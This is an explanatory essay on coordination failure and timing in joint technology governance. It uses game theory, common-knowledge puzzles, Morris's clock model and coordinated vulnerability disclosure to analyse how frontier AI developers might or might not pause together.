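# Coordination failure and timing in the joint governance of powerful technologies

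## What has to be coordinated and how joint action fails

Joint governance of a technology is the attempt by several independent parties to restrain it, regulate it or respond to its dangers together. It is needed when one party's conduct can endanger the others, as with nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, flaws in widely used software and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day). Most of the parties are states and firms. Others are standards bodies, which write technical rules for an industry, and scientists, who take part when their field has to decide whether to pursue a dangerous line of research.

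Parties may need to hold back together, as when governments stop testing a weapon. They may also need to adopt a common rule, release a fix for a flaw that several companies' products share, or respond to an emergency such as an epidemic. A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached by acting together. It can happen even when the parties want the same result, because each waits for the others or some act months before the rest.

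Joint action can fail for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, uses small tables of payoffs to distinguish the main cases.

### Three games

Two parties, A and B, each choose to hold back or advance. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

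| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A advances** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does better by advancing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B advances. The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Greenhouse gas emissions have roughly this structure, since a country keeps the benefit of burning its own fuel and shares the damage with everyone. Trust does not help, because even a party that is certain of the other's restraint gains by advancing. Enforcement can solve the problem by changing the payoffs. If an authority fines each party 2 points for advancing, then advancing yields 2 or −1, and holding back is better in both cases.

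| Assurance game | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A advances** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each party wants to hold back if the other does, but not otherwise. The game has two stable outcomes, both holding back or both advancing, in which neither party gains by changing its choice alone. Depositors at a shaky bank are in this position, since each is content to leave their money there as long as the others do. *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation* (Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos, 2019) describes cooperation in this game as risky rather than costly. Neither party has a reason to cheat a partner who cooperates, so fines are unnecessary, and each party needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back.

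| Chicken | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A advances** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the game of chicken, each party's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. Each wants the other to give way, and both lose most if neither does. Washington and Moscow were in this position during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Confidence that the other side will hold back makes things worse in this game, because it gives a party reason to advance.

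### How much confidence is enough

In the assurance game, let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from advancing. Holding back is better only if 4p is at least p + 2, so A has to be at least two-thirds sure that B will hold back. At even odds, A would advance, because the expected payoff is 2.5 from advancing and 2 from holding back.

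Game theorists call a choice risk dominant if it is the better one for a party that thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. Advancing is risk dominant in this table, although both parties prefer the outcome in which both hold back. The basin of attraction of holding back is a finer measure. It is the highest probability of the other party advancing at which holding back is still the best reply, and here it is one-third.

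In laboratory experiments, cooperation follows the size of the basin more closely than it follows risk dominance. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects and added one of their own. They found that risk dominance alone was neither necessary nor sufficient for most subjects to cooperate. Cooperation rose with the size of the basin, but it varied widely. Among the earlier treatments with basins between 0.1 and 0.5, the share of subjects who cooperated by the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%. A table of payoffs therefore gives some idea of how fragile an agreement is, but little indication of whether a particular group will manage it.

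The payoffs can change. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued from the prisoner's dilemma that states cooperate more readily when being exploited does them little harm. The same holds in the assurance game, where a party needs less trust in the other if it would lose less by holding back alone. If the party that holds back alone gets 1 instead of 0, the confidence it needs drops from two-thirds to one-half.

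### Five AI developers

Suppose that five companies build frontier AI, and that each would pause the development of more capable systems for a time if the other four did. Each has the payoffs in the assurance table, where "B holds back" now means that all four rivals pause. A company still needs to be two-thirds sure of that before it pauses. If it treats its rivals' decisions as independent, it has to be about 90% sure of each one, since 0.9 to the fourth power is about 0.66. If every company is only 85% sure of each rival, it puts the chance that all four will pause at 52%, so all five carry on, even though each was willing to pause and thought each of the others probably was too.

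Experiments support the claim that larger groups cooperate less. They use repeated prisoner's dilemmas, though, in which the prospect of future rounds can make cooperation stable and turn the problem into something close to an assurance game. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the size of the group while holding the main payoffs constant. Cooperation fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. A small temptation to defect can offset much of the effect of size. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), doubling the group to four when cooperation cost $9 left only 3.5% of subjects cooperating at the start. When it cost $1, 79.2% did so in groups of four and 35.7% in groups of ten.

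A real policy comes close to the preference in the example. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, attributes the present form of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to a "collective action problem." It had earlier committed to safety measures regardless of what its competitors did. It now says that it cannot follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, and it makes some commitments depend on what others do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it says it will delay its own development until it matches their precautions, though a published commitment is weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure. Other developers have voiced similar wishes. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace on a single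 Saturday in September 2026.

Whether AI developers and their governments face an assurance game is disputed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that their situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which acceleration by everyone is the only stable outcome even though joint restraint would be better for all. That result requires strong conditions, and the paper allows that under weaker ones acceleration is stable but may not be the only stable outcome, so the situation could still be an assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing also raises the risk to the racer and makes the opponent more likely to race.

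Two formal models suggest that both camps could be right, at different levels of danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The paper compares racing with pacing, where the leading firm slows or stops to let safety catch up. Of these two patterns, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing is when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and which one occurs can depend on what the firms expect of each other.

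*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar range of games between two states that choose between racing and a moratorium. The main variable is the harm from losing control of a superintelligent system, relative to the value of winning safely. Both states pause when that harm is high enough, and both race when it is low. Other conditions produce an assurance game, or a lopsided case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The figures are rough because they assume a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing, based on expert surveys. Governments also act on the harm they perceive, so two governments with the same facts can believe that they are playing different games.

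All these models simplify heavily. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and calls for better models of how parties enforce agreements without a higher authority. The example of the five developers assumes an assurance game. Timing matters most in this case, because no developer has to be forced to pause and doubt alone can prevent the pause. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the pause would fail even with perfect timing.

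### How many must act

The number of parties whose help is essential also varies. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods, whose benefits nobody can be excluded from, partly by who has to supply them. One capable state could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Slowing climate change takes many states that together produce most emissions, but it can succeed without small emitters. Eradicating polio takes every country, because the virus can spread again from the last place that harbours it. Barrett calls this kind of task, where the result depends on whoever contributes least, a weakest link.

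Joint restraint is often a weakest-link task, and then one party can undo the restraint of all the rest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this is dangerous even when nobody is selfish. Suppose five laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, and that publication would in fact do more harm than good. All five care only about the common good, but each has a 10% chance of misjudging the balance and publishing. The chance that a given laboratory stays silent is 0.9, and the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that someone goes ahead. For N parties who each err with probability p, the general formula is

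P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten laboratories the figure is 65%, even though no laboratory is more careless than before. The most optimistic judgement in the group decides the outcome, and a larger group has a more extreme optimist. Australia's plague of rabbits began in roughly this way. Many people could have introduced rabbits, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did.

The same arithmetic applies in the reverse case, where any one party can block something good. When a treaty needs ratification by all five signatories to take effect, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 41% chance of failing.

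The formula assumes that the parties err independently. If all five laboratories rely on the same mistaken report, they err together, and the chance of publication stays at 10% no matter how many laboratories there are. Real groups fall somewhere between these two cases. The model also leaves out rivalry, which adds a motive to go ahead on top of the chance of error.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which a party in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way to do this is to hold a majority vote and have the losers abide by the result. In the example, the group would then act wrongly only if at least three of the five erred at once, and the chance of that is under 1%. American microbiologists took a related approach in 1974, when they agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could settle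 its safety together.

One objection to conformity is that it would also have stopped people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not, and the forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also grant that the curse may have done some good in societies that were already too deferential. Their case is strongest where a mistake is hard to reverse and many parties can make it.

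### When they must act

Some joint actions have to happen at the same moment. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right at five in the morning on 3 September 1967, and switching an hour early would have been as dangerous as switching an hour late. Where no government can set the time, the likely failure is that nobody starts. Each of the five developers wants to know that the others will stop and that they expect it to stop too. This requires something close to common knowledge (everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe the pressure on each company and country "not to unilaterally slow".

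Most joint actions have some timing tolerance, which is how far apart in time the parties' actions can fall before the joint action fails. In July 2008, many makers of the software that looks up internet addresses released fixes for a shared flaw on the same day, because the first fix could have shown attackers where to look in the other products. When parties start too far apart, the delay itself undermines the joint action. The United States restricted sales of advanced chip-making tools to China in October 2022, but Japan's controls took effect only in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September, so Chinese firms had months to buy from those countries. Similarly, if three of the five developers pause in March while the other two keep training new systems, the three may abandon the pause by June.

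Other agreements require the parties to act in a set order. After the crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, and the United States removed its own from Turkey the following spring. Acting in order can leave one party exposed. Ukraine had sent the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia by 1996 in return for promises about its borders, and it could not reverse that step when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. An AI developer that stops first is similarly exposed until its rivals stop.

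A deadline differs from the other demands because it can come from outside the group. Programmers had to repair the world's software for the year 2000 before that year began, whether or not they had agreed on anything. Joint action fails here when it comes too late. The World Health Organization declared the West African Ebola epidemic an international emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak. The five developers could likewise agree to pause too late, after one of them had already built the system that the pause was meant to prevent.

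Even restraint that begins on time must eventually end or be renewed, and it can end in a rush. A party that expects the others to resume has reason to prepare in secret and resume first. The Soviet Union broke a nearly three-year halt in nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, the United States resumed testing two weeks later, and by the end of October the Soviet Union had set off the largest bomb ever exploded. If the five developers spend their pause buying chips and storing up untested ideas, the systems they build in the month after the pause may be a bigger jump than any they would have made without it.

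## Acting at the same moment: common knowledge and timing errors

Each of the five developers would pause if it were confident enough that the others would too. Talking to each other may not give them that confidence. Computer scientists showed in the 1970s that it can fail to do so when messages sometimes go missing, even between two parties who want exactly the same thing. Game theorists later found that small timing errors can cause a similar failure even when every message arrives.

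### The coordinated attack problem

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse a puzzle that the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between. The divisions win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals, A and B, start without a plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

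A sends B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, and B would not attack without it, so A needs a confirmation. B sends one but does not know whether it arrived. B knows that A will not attack without it, so B needs a confirmation of the confirmation. No number of messages removes this uncertainty, even if every message arrives.

The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. If the messenger delivers none, B has heard nothing and stays in camp, so there is no joint attack. Now suppose that k messages cannot secure a joint attack, but some plan secures one with k + 1. Whoever sends the last message gets no reply, so that general attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and would attack even if the messenger were captured on the last trip. The plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone, so the other general must also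 attack whether or not the last message arrives. But then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore no finite number of messages can secure a joint attack, and under any plan that guarantees nobody attacks alone, neither general ever attacks.

Letting the generals attack at different times does not help. Halpern and Moses show that over such a channel, no plan can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. A plan can, however, make it very likely that both attack.

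### Levels of knowledge

The generals lack common knowledge. If E(F) means that everyone in a group knows a fact F, then E²(F) means that everyone knows that everyone knows F, and E³(F) adds another "everyone knows that" in front. F is common knowledge if E(F), E²(F), E³(F) and so on are all true.

The differences between these levels affect what people can do. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with an old puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Suppose Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Both know that at least one child is muddy, so E holds for that fact. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows, and E² fails.

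Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either can prove that they themselves are muddy. Both answer no. Alice can work out from Bob's answer that she is muddy, because if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen that and known at once that his own was muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both answer yes. Their father told them only what they could already see, but without the announcement they would have kept answering no however often he asked. Telling each child privately would not have helped either.

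Two levels of knowledge are enough for two muddy children, but a guaranteed joint attack requires every level. Suppose the generals have a plan that never lets one attack alone, and they are now attacking. A's decision depends only on what A has seen and heard, so A attacks in every situation that would look the same to A. Under the plan, B attacks in all those situations too, so A knows that both are attacking. The same reasoning applies to B, so whenever both attack, both know it. Since this holds in every situation that either general considers possible, both also know that both know it, and the argument repeats without end. Each delivered message adds only one level, so no finite number of messages is enough.

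Everyone in a group must also gain common knowledge at the same instant, because having it includes knowing that the others have it. If A had it at noon and B only at 12:01, then at noon A would know that B had it when B did not, which is impossible because nobody can know something false. Exactly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, so a group that doesn't yet have it can act this way only if everyone learns something at exactly the same time.

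### When every message arrives

A reliable messenger does not solve this if its travel time is uncertain. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) gives the example of a message from A to B that always arrives, after either one second or two. B does not know when A sends it.

If a message takes either one or two seconds to arrive, A can be sure two seconds after sending it that B has it. B does not know how long the message took. If it took one second, A is not yet sure that it has arrived, so B has to wait another second after receiving it to be sure that A knows. If the message took two seconds, that wait ends three seconds after A sent it, so A has to wait three seconds to be sure that B knows that A knows. Each further layer of "A knows that B knows" takes another second. Common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, so A and B never reach it.

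The cause is uncertainty about the delay. If both knew that the message took exactly two seconds, its contents would be common knowledge two seconds after A sent it. A could also solve the problem by writing the time of sending on the message, provided both read the same clock. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if there is always some doubt about when each party starts and how long messages take, nothing can become common knowledge that was not common knowledge at the outset. Taken strictly, this applies to all human interaction. Gonczarowski and Moses observe that two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of it, because the brain takes a slightly uncertain time to process what it sees.

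People do make deals, so they must manage with something weaker than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define a weaker state, in which everyone comes to know a fact within some short interval, knows that everyone will know it within that interval, and so on. This is enough to coordinate actions that must happen within that interval of each other. For example, a broadcast that is sure to reach everyone within a minute can coordinate a group whose members can act up to a minute apart. The software companies that released their fixes on the same day in July 2008 did not need to synchronize their releases to the second.

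That would settle the matter for computers, which follow whatever instructions they have. But states and firms decide at each moment whether the plan is still worth following, so small doubts can grow.

### The electronic mail game

Most generals would accept a small risk of attacking alone rather than require a guarantee that the other will attack. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, analyze what happens when generals accept this risk. In their version, only A learns whether the enemy is prepared, and A sends a message only if the enemy is unprepared. Suppose each general gains 1 from a joint attack on an unprepared enemy, loses 10 by attacking alone or attacking a prepared enemy, and gets 0 by staying in camp. The enemy has a 10% chance of being prepared, and each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

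If the generals follow orders, the problem almost disappears. Their commander tells A to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and B to attack whenever a message arrives. They then attack together 89.1% of the time, compared with 90% under perfect communication, and A attacks alone only 0.9% of the time.

Now suppose the generals decide for themselves, and confirm every message and every confirmation until one gets lost. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) introduced this problem. The possible situations are as follows.

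| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Enemy prepared, no message sent | 10% |
| Enemy unprepared, A's message lost | 0.9% |
| A's message arrives, B's confirmation lost | 0.891% |
| B's confirmation arrives, A's reply lost | 0.882% |
| At least three messages arrive | 87.3% |

A general who attacks gains 1 if the other also attacks and loses 10 otherwise, so a general should attack only if at least 10/11 (91%) sure that the other will. If B receives no message, either the enemy is prepared (prior probability 10%) or A's message was lost (0.9%). B therefore puts the chance that the enemy is prepared at about 92% and stays in camp.

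Now suppose A has sent a message and received no confirmation. Either the message was lost (0.9%) or the confirmation was (0.891%). A therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that B heard nothing and will stay in camp, so A stays too. Now suppose B received the message and confirmed it, but got no reply. It is again slightly more likely than not that B's confirmation was lost, rather than A's reply. In that case A has no confirmation and will not attack, so B will not either. The same reasoning applies to every later row of the table. Even after a thousand successful messages, when both generals know that the enemy is unprepared and each knows that the other knows it, to a depth of hundreds of levels, they still do not attack.

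Morris and Shin's remedy is to stop confirming, so that A can infer nothing from silence. A sends one message and attacks, and B attacks if the message arrives. A is 99% sure that it will, which is above the required 91%, so neither general has a reason to depart from the plan, and the joint attack again takes place 89.1% of the time. The confirmations did harm because, once A expected a reply, silence meant that B had probably heard nothing.

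So a single message can bring a group closer to common knowledge than a long series of confirmations. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) offers a better measure of that closeness, called common p-belief, which replaces knowledge with a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if each member of the group puts its probability at p or higher, each also puts the probability that all of them do so at p or higher, and so on without end. With the single message, the enemy's unreadiness becomes common 0.99-belief once the message arrives. With endless confirmations, it never becomes common p-belief for any p of one-half or more. The generals need a p of 10/11, and two parties in the assurance game of the previous section would need two-thirds. Morris and Shin report more generally that if each party strictly prefers to join in when the facts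 are common knowledge, it still does so under common p-belief when p is close enough to 1.

The trouble also depends on who bears the loss when coordination breaks down. Suppose a general who stays in camp while the other attacks also loses 10. Staying put is no longer safe, and a general now needs to be only 10/21, or 48%, sure that the other will attack. Because this threshold is below one-half, the unravelling no longer rules out a joint attack. Morris and Shin show that one is possible under any system of messages, even the endless confirmations, as long as the enemy is unlikely to be prepared. If the chance of a prepared enemy is 1%, the generals can attack together at least 89% of the time. For AI, this means that a pause is much less fragile if a developer that carries on alone also suffers for it.

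### Clocks that disagree

In Rubinstein's game, the messages are unreliable. Morris (1995), in *Co-operation and Timing*, removes the messages, leaves only a small difference between clocks, and gets an even starker result.

The model fits the N developers well. Each loses c for every day it pauses. On days when all N pause, each receives k, so its net gain is k − c. A developer that doesn't pause gets 0. Each follows its own clock, and the clocks started at different moments within a short interval. No developer can see another's clock or whether another has paused.

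1. Let q be the probability, in one developer's eyes, that all the others are pausing at this moment. Pausing brings an expected qk and costs c, so it is worthwhile only if q is greater than c/k.
2. Suppose there is a plan under which some developers eventually pause. Let m be the earliest clock reading at which any of them is due to start, and consider the developer that starts then.
3. No other developer starts before its own clock reads m. For all the others to be pausing already, all their clocks must read m or later. That means this developer's clock has to be the slowest in the group.
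4. The clocks all err in the same way, so each is equally likely to be the slowest. The developer therefore gives a probability of 1/N to being the last to start, and q can be no higher than 1/N.
5. If c/k is greater than 1/N, starting at m loses money on average, and the developer would rather wait a little. But its start was the earliest in the plan, so the developers would not all follow the plan. The same objection defeats every plan with an earliest start, and so nobody ever pauses.

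If c/k is at most 1/N, a joint pause is possible but not certain, because the outcome in which nobody pauses is also stable.

If the cost is 3 and the gross benefit is 10, c/k is 0.3. With five developers, 1/N is 0.2. The developer due to start first expects 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 a day at that moment, so the pause never begins. With three developers, 1/N is 0.33 and the first developer expects +0.33 a day, so a joint pause is possible. Four developers would fail because 1/N would be 0.25, which is still below 0.3.

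This calculation does not depend on the size of the clock error. If the clocks differ by at most one second, whoever goes first risks losing one second of income to gain 7 a day for as long as the pause lasts. Each developer would sign a contract to go first if it could. Without a contract, the developer due to start first does slightly better by waiting, and nobody reacts because nobody can see it wait. The others can work this out too, so each has reason to delay its own start, and the pause never begins.

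In Morris and Shin's version for two generals, A sends B a message that arrives either at once or after one second, with equal odds. A general loses more per second by attacking alone than he gains per second by attacking together. A plans to attack x seconds after sending the message, and B plans to attack y seconds after receiving it. At y seconds after sending, A thinks there is only an even chance that B has started, so A waits one more second, and x = y + 1. At x − 1 seconds after receiving the message, B also thinks there is only an even chance that A has started, so B waits one more second, and y = x. The two equations cannot both be true, so no pair of finite delays is stable.

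This has the same cause as the failure in the electronic mail game. For any p above 1/N, no statement about what time it is ever becomes common p-belief among parties with such clocks. *Coordination, timing and common knowledge* (Morris, 2014) argues that the parallel is general, and that timing frictions play much the same role when parties act over time as gaps in information do when they act only once.

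### How far to believe it

The clocks stand for a broader uncertainty about timing. Governments and companies can agree on what time it is, but they are unsure when a ministry's order will take effect, or when a rival will really switch off its last large training run. Morris sketches a more realistic version that covers this. Pausing becomes worthwhile only at some unpredictable moment, and each party hears the news within a short interval afterward. By the same reasoning, the parties in a large group can't use the news to start pausing together, because each thinks it unlikely that it was the last to hear.

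One objection is that real people do not reason through endless layers of this kind, and after a while simply assume that everyone has got the message. Morris replies that this assumption does not solve the problem here. Someone who assumes that all the clocks have started still has no reason to think that their own is the slowest, and still gives a probability of only 1/N to being last. Most of the problem therefore arises at the first step of the argument, which takes no unusual cleverness. The reply is less convincing for small groups. If c/k is 0.3 and there are four developers, the first to start expects to lose only 0.5 a day for a second or so, and it is hard to believe that a board of directors would abandon a valuable pause over that.

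The model also lets parties start and stop at any instant, which firms rarely can. In *Dynamic coordination with timing frictions*, Guimaraes, Machado and Pereira (2017) model a large population whose members get random chances to choose between two actions and are stuck with their choice until their next chance. An action's value depends on changing outside conditions and on how many others are currently taking it. They prove that rational players can reach only one equilibrium. Timing frictions therefore need not rule out joint action. In this setting, they make the outcome depend on outside conditions and what people have already done, rather than on expectations alone.

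Gonczarowski and Moses think that the traditional definition of common knowledge is wrong for a world in which things happen over time, and that its requirement of simultaneity is an accident. Their definition ties each party's knowledge to an event in that party's life, such as sending or receiving a message. A message is common knowledge in their sense if A, when sending it, knows that B, when receiving it, will know that A, when sending it, knew its contents, and so on without end. The two definitions agree where nothing changes over time. If carrier pigeons always arrive, a letter sent by pigeon is common knowledge under the new definition between the sender at release and the receiver on arrival, seven or eight hours later.

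The condition they find is that, in every possible course of history, either all of the events happen, though not necessarily at the same time, or none does. Guaranteed delivery is enough to meet this condition, even if the delivery time is unknown.

They illustrate this with two generals who want to attack at sundown. Each must start preparing at least an hour before, and the preparation is wasted if the attack does not follow. Around noon, A learns that conditions will be good and sends a rider to B. The rider is certain to arrive within one to two hours, but the generals have only the sun to tell the time by. Common knowledge in the traditional sense does not arise before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. Yet A can safely start preparing when the rider leaves, and B when the rider arrives. The rider reaches B by about two o'clock, which leaves B enough time, and neither general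 has any reason to do otherwise.

This is consistent with Morris, whose parties also receive everything they need and still never start. The two cases differ in how much a party loses by acting early. A loses nothing by preparing at noon while B prepares at two, because only the attack at sundown matters, and the sun sets for both at the same time. Morris's developers lose money for every moment they pause alone. Joint governance involves both kinds of task. Repairing software before the year 2000 was like preparing for sundown, since a company lost little by finishing in June. A pause in AI development is closer to Morris's case, because a developer loses part of its lead each day it pauses alone.

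The new definition does not help when messages can get lost, because one of the two events can then occur without the other. Gonczarowski and Moses accept that common knowledge is indeed missing in Rubinstein's game. Common p-belief, which they adapt to events in the same way, is still the right tool there and wherever a failed attempt is harmful but bearable.

Experiments give some support to the idea that people treat common knowledge as special. In 2014 the psychologist Kyle Thomas and colleagues had participants choose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. More participants took the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger had told both of them. On a strict reading of the theory, nobody informed by the messenger would take the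 risk if the stakes were steep enough, but some did. However, the stakes were small, only two people had to agree, and the experiment did not involve clocks or delays, so it supports the claim that public announcements help but does not test Morris's 1/N.

### Ways around the problem

Morris concludes that the ability to see and respond to what others do must be crucial, because parties who cannot see each other act should fail to coordinate, yet coordination happens all the time. In the developers' case, suppose that each can see within a day whether a rival has paused. If four have visibly paused, the fifth gains 7 a day by joining them. The fourth knows this and so joins once three have paused, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. If each takes a day to respond, the first developer pauses for four days before the group is complete. It loses 12 in that time and recovers this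 in less than two days of joint pausing. A four-day lag therefore does not prevent coordination here, although a clock error of one second did when nobody could see the others act.

This chain works only if each developer is sure what the later ones want. If one of the five secretly prefers to race, the others take losses for a pause that never becomes complete. Developers must also be able to see that others have paused. A halt in model training is harder to see than a factory closure, and verifying it requires its own methods.

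Public events get closer to common knowledge than private messages do, as the muddy children's father and the loudspeaker both illustrate. A signing ceremony does this because each signatory watches the others sign and sees them watching. *Faulty Communication* finds that the coordination failure in the electronic mail game persists when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. Five developers who held a series of smaller meetings, each public to those present, could therefore still fail to coordinate. If the whole group cannot meet, a mediator may be enough. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of leaving one to inform the other, and they can then coordinate as long as messages seldom fail. An international body could fill that role by sending one notice to all parties at once. On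 Morris and Shin's argument, it should not make the start depend on an endless round of acknowledgements.

Other remedies follow from the condition that c/k must be no more than 1/N. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3, a pause among three developers can begin but a pause among five cannot, so it may help to start with a small group. Its members must still gain enough without the outsiders, which is doubtful if the outsiders are close behind. It can also help if the pause does not need everyone. Suppose any four of the five developers are enough to produce the full benefit for those who pause. The developer due to start first then needs only three others to have started before it, which happens if its clock is the slowest or second slowest. The probability of this is 2/5, which is more than the c/k of 0.3, so the pause can begin.

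Reducing what a developer loses by acting alone has the same effect. Five developers could start if that loss fell from 3 to 2, and ten if it fell to 1. A government might reduce it by compensating whoever stops first, or the developers might begin with a restriction that loses them little, such as pausing only their largest training runs. A binding contract would work even better, because Morris's developers fail only because they can't commit themselves in advance.

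The simplest remedy is to agree on a date in advance. A clock that everyone can see creates common knowledge, which unreliable messages cannot do. Halpern and Moses give the example that at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. If, before they parted, the two generals had agreed to attack at dawn on Thursday, they would not have needed a messenger. In Morris's model, too, perfectly matched clocks make it possible for any number of parties to start together, as long as the benefit exceeds the cost.

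Parties can sometimes settle on the same date without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such choices focal points, options that stand out so clearly that everyone expects everyone else to choose them, even though many others would work as well. The first of January and the anniversary of a treaty stand out in this way more than an arbitrary date such as the seventeenth of March.

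The drawback of a fixed date is that it doesn't adjust to events. If the danger becomes clear in April, a pause set for the following January comes nine months late, and if the danger never materialises, the parties pause unnecessarily. Morris accepts that parties may be able to start at a set time and ignore any news, but whether this is worthwhile depends on when conditions were likely to change.

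Trying to fix this with a more flexible rule, under which each party adjusts its actions to its own reading of the situation, can go badly wrong, as Morris and Shin show. Two friends want to meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but each cares most about standing where the other is. One lives there and sees the weather, while the other has a forecast that is right 99% of the time. To allow for the 1% chance that they are acting on different weather, each picks a spot slightly nearer the middle than the other's. The distance between the local's dry-day and wet-day spots therefore has to be 98% of the distance between the visitor's two spots, and the visitor's has to be 98% of the local's. Both conditions hold only if the distances are zero, so the friends meet at the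 same place in all weather and ignore the forecast.

The result holds for any imperfect forecast, however good, as long as the parties can choose any point on a continuous scale. Governments face such a choice when they decide how far to slow down AI development or at what level of risk to stop, and no two of them will have identical estimates of the danger. This favours agreements with a few crude options and a shared calendar date, even though each party could have designed something cleverer for itself.

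## Fixed release dates: how security flaws are disclosed together

A security flaw is a mistake in software or hardware that lets an attacker read or change what they should not. For decades, competing technology companies whose products share a flaw have disclosed it together on an agreed date. Specialists call this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

### How an embargo works

The finder of a flaw, often an independent researcher or an employee of a rival company, reports it to the vendors whose products contain it. Everyone who knows about the flaw accepts an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until a shared release date. On that date the vendors release their fixes and the finder publishes an explanation. If there are many vendors, a coordinator passes on the report, follows their progress and settles arguments about the date. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon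 University has done this since 1988.

A vendor that releases its fix early protects its own customers but endangers those of other vendors with the same flaw. Attackers compare the product before and after the fix to see what changed, then look for the same weakness in other vendors' products. If this takes them three days and the slowest vendor releases its fix ten days after the fastest, its customers have no fix for a week after attackers understand the flaw. The timing tolerance in this example is about three days, and it shrinks as attackers get better tools.

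Waiting is also risky, because someone else may find the flaw. In 2017, RAND researchers estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in one secret collection within a year, while Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure for other software at 15% to 20%. Both estimates predate AI systems that can search for flaws, so the rates are probably higher now. Secrecy also reduces the pressure on the vendor to release a fix. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that once a flaw was public, its vendor became nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

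Finders therefore tend to set a deadline when they report a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, allows 90. They sometimes grant extensions, but a vendor cannot count on getting one just because its fix isn't ready.

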